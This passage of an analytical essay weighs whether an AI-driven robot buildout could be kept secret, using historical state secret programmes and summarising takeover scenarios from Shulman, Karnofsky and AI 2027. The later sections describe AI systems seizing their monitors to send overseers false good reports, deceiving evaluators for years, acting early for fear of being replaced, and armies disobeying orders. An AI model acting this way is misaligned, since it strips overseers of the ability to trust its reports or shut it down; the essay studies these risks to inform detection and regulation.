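A project making 1,000 robots a year would lack most of these signs. It would need 6,000 planetary and 4,000 cycloidal reducers, or 0.2% of world output of each, and 3 tonnes of magnets. At Denain and Rivière's density, the factory would occupy 11,000 square feet, about the size of a small supermarket. A small maker would probably need more space. At RoboFab's current production rate, 1,000 robots would take at least 140,000 square feet, which is still the size of an ordinary warehouse.

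Some evidence would remain at this scale. Chinese magnet exports would still need licences, and a gear maker's sales staff would still know who had ordered 6,000 units. The project's workers would also know something about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes could still work if AI development were split among fairly small computing sites, and they should also work for small robot workshops. But someone assembling robots for what looks like a start-up might not realise that anything is wrong.

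A thousand robots could do little of what Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need, though. Even if each worked long enough hours to replace three people, they couldn't have staffed the Wright engine factory at Lockland, which planned for 10,000 workers. The project would need many more robots to become a threat through their labour. If its annual output started at a thousand and grew 2.8-fold each year, the rate Denain and Rivière give for wartime fighters, it would pass 100,000 after four and a half years and reach a million after almost seven. A small secret project growing at the wartime rate would therefore become large enough for suppliers to notice, while slower growth would keep it small for longer.

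Much more advanced technology could weaken this argument. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, has discussed a "seed", a remote facility with enough equipment to make its own tools and gradually rebuild an industrial economy. He concedes that it would have to be very large with today's technology. A small one would depend on manufacturing methods that nobody has yet invented, so we could learn little about it from Epoch's figures for gears and floor space.

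### Secret programmes run by states

States have hidden far larger projects than a 100,000-robot factory, which seems to count against the idea that someone would notice.

| Programme | Size | How long it stayed secret | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | About 130,000 workers at its peak | About three years, to August 1945 | Soviet spies, during the war |
| German air rearmament | 368 aircraft built in 1933, 1,968 in 1934 | Officially to March 1935 | Journalists in the 1920s, then foreign governments |
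| Soviet biological weapons | Nearly 50 institutes and plants, plus five military sites | Nearly two decades | Western governments, through defectors |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a workforce and physical plant comparable in size to those of the American car industry, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many more people passed through the project than worked on it at any one time. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates on his blog, Restricted Data, that about one in 250 Americans worked on the bomb at some point during the war.

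Most workers on the atomic bomb project didn't know what they were making, but its official history still records more than 1,500 leaks, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act, but the history attributes the secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, among others, was passing substantial information to the Soviet Union. Officials still believed in 1944 that none had reached foreign spies, as *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) recounts.

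The project also had the backing of the American state. It could take land for its sites, and it could use the top AAA priority rating when it couldn't otherwise get materials. When copper was short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury for its magnet windings. Secrecy made it harder to get workers and supplies, according to Atomic Archive, but White House support assured its director, General Leslie Groves, of funding.

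German rearmament is closer to a robot buildout, because it involved mass production. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having military aircraft. In the 1920s the German army trained pilots and tested aircraft in the Soviet Union, and in 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed part of this cooperation. After Hitler took power in 1933, aircraft production grew more than fivefold in one year, faster than American military aircraft output grew in any year of the war. Production started from a tiny base, and many of the aircraft were trainers, but it shows that officially denied production can grow very fast. However, German manufacturers had state orders and state credit, and other governments soon learned of the buildup. Churchill warned Parliament about the German air force months before Hitler announced it in March 1935.

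The Soviet bioweapons programme lasted longest. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes a network of institutes that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries and a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. Shulman puts its staff at about 50,000. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which made Western governments suspicious. They learned the programme's size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. According to FAS, he revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

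So tens of thousands of people can work on a secret for years. But these programmes hid from foreigners and the public, while their own governments supplied the land, money and police. An unauthorised robot project would have to hide from the government of the country it was in. It also couldn't appeal to its workers' patriotism unless it lied to them about who they worked for.

Two of the programmes also needed to produce very little. A few bombs were enough to justify the Manhattan Project, and a biological weapon can be very small, whereas robots are useful in large numbers and in places where people would see them. However, the table includes only programmes that were eventually exposed, so it would omit any smaller one that stayed secret.

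### Robots that people build willingly

Arguments that AI could take over seldom depend on a secret factory. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described how people might build the robots themselves. In his scenario, AI systems that already do most AI research find weaknesses in the computers that train and monitor them, and take over the monitoring, so people keep receiving good reports. Countries that distrust one another approve vast robot industries and automated armies because each fears being left behind. Eventually an automated army disobeys an order.

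On this account, the AI systems have a good reason not to start a project of their own. Large data centres are few and easy to find, so an early revolt would put the systems' hardware at risk, while waiting would bring them more resources. Shulman says they could use stolen money to hire people for small jobs, but that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national-scale military.

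Shulman thinks some AI systems might act early because they fear discovery or expect a newer generation to replace them. They could then offer technology to a country that was behind in AI, in return for factories and workers. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. If one did, the project would gain that state's legal powers, but it would still depend on the country's industry. Among Shulman's examples, China could supply millions of precision gears, but North Korea could not.

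Karnofsky's main scenario also relies on willing people. In it, companies run huge numbers of AI systems and connect them to robots because it is profitable. The systems mostly behave well until they can act together and win, because isolated attacks would fail. He still thinks they would need a headquarters, since people could otherwise shut down the places where most of the servers are. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to his post, counts the headquarters among the more dramatic parts of his argument. The headquarters would matter less if AI systems already ran much of the world's military equipment. Karnofsky says defending territory could then be fairly easy.

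In AI 2027, people even get a warning when a whistleblower leaks evidence that the leading American system may be misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The American system's successor could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and earns more authority. The American and Chinese systems then each persuade their own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. The robot factories that follow are public knowledge, and AI 2027's plot summary notes that the humans wanted to deploy the AI widely anyway.

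A scenario can only show that the story is coherent, but the claim that people would want the robots has better support. Before the robots could do much useful work, Tesla cleared a car line for Optimus and investors backed more than 150 Chinese humanoid companies. Davidson and Hadshar expect the incentives to build them to become enormous, since cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and rival states would compete for the military technology. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Kokotajlo, also mentions the economic and military advantages of building a robot economy first.

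The weak point of the open route is that the AI systems would have to deceive their evaluators for years, even when asked for plans to suppress a robot rebellion. Shulman calls the AI systems' position "astonishingly difficult", and in 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. The robots would also have many owners and run different companies' software, so controlling one maker's fleet would not mean controlling them all. However, a few makers might dominate, and the software updates that let a company improve all its robots overnight could also change whom they obey.

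Inspecting factories and tracking gear sales would do little to detect this danger, because the robots would be where their owners expected them to be. Shulman would monitor the software that controls what AI systems are trained to do and the software that checks what they are doing. He thinks the concentrated supply chain for AI would help mainly beforehand, by giving governments a chance to regulate development while they can still enforce the rules.
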